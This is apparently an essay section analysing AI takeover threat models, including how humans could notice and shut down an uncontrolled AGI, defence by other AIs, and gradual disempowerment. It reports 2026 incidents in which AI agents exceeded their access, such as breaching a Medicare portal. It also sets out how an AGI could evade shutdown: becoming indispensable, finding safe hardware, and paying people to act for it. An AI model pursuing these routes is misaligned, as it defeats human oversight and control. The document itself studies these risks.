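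Companies may have good commercial reasons to let AI direct their workers. Forethought expects this to happen before factories are fully automated, with cameras and microphones that let an AI watch each worker and give advice in real time. It estimates that better instructions, better-run firms and former office workers moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold, before any improvement in robots. An AI would then not have to recruit a secret workforce, because employers would already have told their staff to follow its instructions.

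One commenter on Mowshowitz's polls suggested that an AI might keep humans as serfs for 10,000 years, because they repair themselves, reproduce and handle complicated tasks more cheaply than any foreseeable machine. In the debate with Cotra, Lee accepted that an AI could theoretically run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if those people were willing. He did not think they would tolerate it, and he hoped they wouldn't.

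## Human resistance and shutdown

The remaining obstacle in Wentworth's dialogue is human resistance. Pinky expects to take over the management of some institutions but thinks it is very unlikely to get all of them, because people will push back as soon as they know what is going on. It attributes this to status, since people hate it when someone overturns their hierarchy, and a quick takeover has to overturn some hierarchies. Eventually some leaders will refuse, and Pinky could not remove them without breaking a lot of laws.

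Brian concludes that they can either stay within the law and compete economically and politically, which is slow, or break it and fight, which they do not yet have the factories or robots to do. Pinky calls this an oversimplification but accepts the outline.

The argument applies best to a fast takeover, in which a minister who lost her job within a week would notice. In a slower one, she might let software draft her decisions and, five years later, sign whatever it drafts, while keeping her office and title. If people mainly defend their status, an AI that left everyone's status alone might meet little resistance.

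### What a shutdown would require

A leader who says no to an AI must also be able to stop it. In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz asks how difficult it would be to shut down an uncontrolled AGI, and whether people would do it. His narrower questions can be arranged as steps that people would have to complete: notice the AGI, agree on what it was, find it, decide to act, accept the economic damage and get other countries to cooperate.

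In a companion essay, *Stages of Survival*, Mowshowitz questions the common assumptions that humanity would do whatever was necessary to shut down an AGI loose on the internet and would have the means to do so. He considers both "highly uncertain" in the most likely scenarios, even if the AGI does nothing clever to defend itself.

Several events in 2026 tested parts of this chain, but none involved an uncontrolled AGI. In each case the developer still had the model and could turn it off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The 2026 events were low on persistence, so they were an easier test than the one Mowshowitz has in mind.

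Mowshowitz asks when humanity would collectively notice the AGI, who "we" would be, and whether those who knew would spread the news or hide it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

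Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline based on OpenAI's account and press reports. OpenAI discovered the agent's activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of a different incident. It wanted to finish investigating before giving the Australians a detailed account, and on 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. The agency read the email the next day, told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about how long OpenAI had taken.

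Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI spent about 58 unaware of the breach and 26 investigating it. An AI with Pinky's speed could do 230 years of thinking in that time. The delay was partly because the breach did little damage, and people would notice a large attack sooner. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff must then pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But these tools cover only OpenAI's own training and testing. If a model were running on someone else's computers, OpenAI might have no records to review.

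Once people noticed something, they would have to agree on what it was. Mowshowitz asks how confident they would be, whether they would accept that the AGI had rights, and how much AGIs would influence that debate. He also asks whether people would change their criteria after a warning sign so that they could pretend it wasn't one. In *Stages of Survival*, he adds that an AGI might gain control of some people, by paying them or by other means. It might then be hard to prove that the AGI was directing the person and not the reverse. Public debate may not help much. On EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), he blamed the shallow debate about extinction on the assumption that everyone must be either for or against technological progress. People who think this way may judge an incident by which side it helps.

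How easily people could find the AGI depends mostly on its hardware. Mowshowitz asks whether it would depend on a few cloud services that people could shut off, and whether it would be tied to particular buildings that people could identify and reach. Its need for hardware is probably the biggest obstacle to a takeover at first, because advanced AI needs large data centres that people have to supply with power and spare parts. The obstacle would shrink if hardware became cheaper, or if a country, company or other AGI gave the AGI a safe place to run. Mowshowitz takes the possibility of such help seriously because people had already campaigned to "free" Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot.

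Stopping a model can be quick when the developer controls the hardware. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At Pinky's speed, 35 seconds is still nearly ten hours of thinking, but that is far less than 84 days. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

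Governments would also have to be willing to act. Mowshowitz asks whether they would do so only if the AGI was committing crimes, and how far they would override rules and norms. The US Commerce Department partly answered these questions in June 2026, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on the administration's de facto licensing of AI. So a government can use existing law to act against leading models, although in this case it was dealing with an American company that could obey an order.

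The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and customers could use other models in the meantime. Mowshowitz's questions concern much greater economic damage. He asks how long people would be willing to shut down the internet, and whether they could even if they wanted to. The AGI might be able to inflict major damage, or its absence might cause major damage, and it might also be generating a great deal of wealth. If an AGI handled payments for a third of a country's shops, turning it off would close those shops for a while, and their owners would lobby against it. This seems to be the weakest point in relying on a shutdown, because an AGI could become expensive to remove just by being useful.

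Finally, a shutdown in one country achieves little if the AGI can run in another. Mowshowitz thinks coordinating a shutdown is like getting countries to slow down AI development, but often harder. Even two American companies did not act together in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and noted that neither company was stopping. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, so this was not necessarily a failure of coordination. But governments facing an uncontrolled AGI could also honestly disagree about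 whether they needed to act.

Mowshowitz expresses his doubts about human resistance most clearly in his questions about an AGI gathering power on the internet. "Would we suddenly act as a united front, do the right thing?" he asks. He then asks what that would accomplish and why anyone would expect it.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six links would be as misleading as multiplying those of the steps in an AI's plan. People can try again, and they might cut off the large cloud services without knowing which one the AGI was using. The links also tend to be correlated. If an AGI attacked a power grid, people would notice it, agree that it was hostile and accept major losses to stop it. If it obeyed the law and made money for its customers, almost every link would be weaker.

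### Defence by other AIs

Other AIs could help people resist a takeover. In a debate that Mowshowitz covered in *AI #27*, a 2023 newsletter, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that the harm an AI can do depends on its power relative to other systems, not its absolute power. Other systems could, for example, detect propaganda or develop vaccines against engineered viruses. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, agreed in principle but doubted that near-term technology could do this. The best existing examples he could think of were spam and malware detection, and he thought neither was great.

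Mowshowitz replied that attack does not automatically have the advantage over defence, "but that is definitely the way to bet". A defender has to choose what to protect, and an attacker can largely observe those choices before deciding where to strike. Vaccinating a population in advance costs many orders of magnitude more than the cheapest attack that would still work. He thinks the world has stayed fairly safe so far because people fear retaliation, have similar amounts of power, and are ready to enforce norms even against their own interests. He does not expect most of these conditions to hold for AI.

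His examples are about preventing every possible attack, which is harder than stopping one AGI from growing. An escaped AGI would probably start with far less computing power than the companies and governments hunting it. Their AIs could look for signs of the escaped AGI's activity and take the profitable work before it did. Mowshowitz accepts in *Stages of Survival* that limiting an AGI's resources might be enough to contain it, and that this is much more plausible if similarly capable AGIs are competing with it.

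This plan relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the idea that controlled AIs can keep their share of influence by copying whatever methods uncontrolled ones use to gain it. Mowshowitz doubts that this would work if the controlled AIs had to obey laws that the others ignored. How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap. If controlled AIs started with 99 per cent of all computing power and doubled it every 18 months, while uncontrolled AIs doubled theirs every year, the uncontrolled side would take about 20 years to catch up. That would leave a long time to find and shut down at least some of them, although they could launch a sudden attack before catching up.

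In 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face defended itself using GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. This supports Belrose's claim that defenders can use AI too, but the attackers still got in.

Mowshowitz also objects that people might defeat a hostile AI and still lose control of their own defences. The defenders' AI would have to keep pace with the attacker's, so people would have to give it more and more effective control.

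### Giving up control voluntarily

Competition could have the same effect without any attack. Suppose two shipping companies use the same AI, but one requires a manager to approve every quote and the other sends quotes instantly. If customers prefer the faster company, the slower one will probably drop the approvals. This could happen even if both companies make sensible decisions and nobody disobeys instructions.

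Mowshowitz's baseline scenario is that people at every level of society who keep control for themselves will lose to those who hand it to AI, as he argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. People would then see many AI systems operating legally, by their owners' choice, rather than an escaped AGI, so no clear event would prompt resistance. He asks why anyone who thinks people cannot coordinate to pause AI development would expect them to coordinate against using AI, which he considers much harder.

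Mowshowitz was responding to work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. Their paper *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people influence society explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because economies and states need them to take part. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike, for example, puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Mowshowitz adds that even dictators have had to keep people alive to work and fight, and have had to worry about rebellion.

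Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, requiring human oversight of important decisions. Mowshowitz expects this to be expensive and hard to enforce across borders. The overseers might also know that they can't judge the decisions well and that they could lose their jobs for slowing things down. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he writes that people who nominally have control but cannot exercise it have still lost control. A minister who signs whatever software drafts for her is in that position, even if nobody has threatened her status.

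The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed, and thought AIs were far more likely to check and balance one another than to collude worldwide. Mowshowitz replied that his argument does not require AIs to collude, and that people would have to collude to keep any control. He argues that checks and balances among AIs would not protect people, just as those among humans do not keep monkeys alive. He also thinks Cowen assumes that people will own and therefore control every AI, whereas many owners will choose to let their AIs act autonomously.

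*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the most convincing versions of the scenario depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining too much power. If everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them, it is less clear why they would all lose. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader argued that a corrigible AI, by which the reader meant one that works as an extension of its user, would solve the problem. One of the paper's authors answered that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective problems. If every side in an arms race had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement or find more sophisticated ways to threaten one another. The author was uncertain and said the crux was whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

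Companies sometimes accept burdens that their rivals avoid. OpenAI's new monitoring has a 20 per cent compute overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and the company paused some training while Anthropic continued. Competition therefore does not force every developer to give up control at the first opportunity. However, a few months of restraint by one company is weak evidence about what would happen over decades.

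Mowshowitz quotes Davidad, who thought in early 2025 that human extinction was still 10 to 20 years away because robotics is hard, but that an irrecoverable loss of control might be only one to five years away. Mowshowitz found this plausible. He thought that point might already have passed with the release of r1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, leaving humanity with no way out "that it is plausibly willing to take". But what people are willing to do can change. Less than two years later, the US government forced a leading developer to withdraw its best models.
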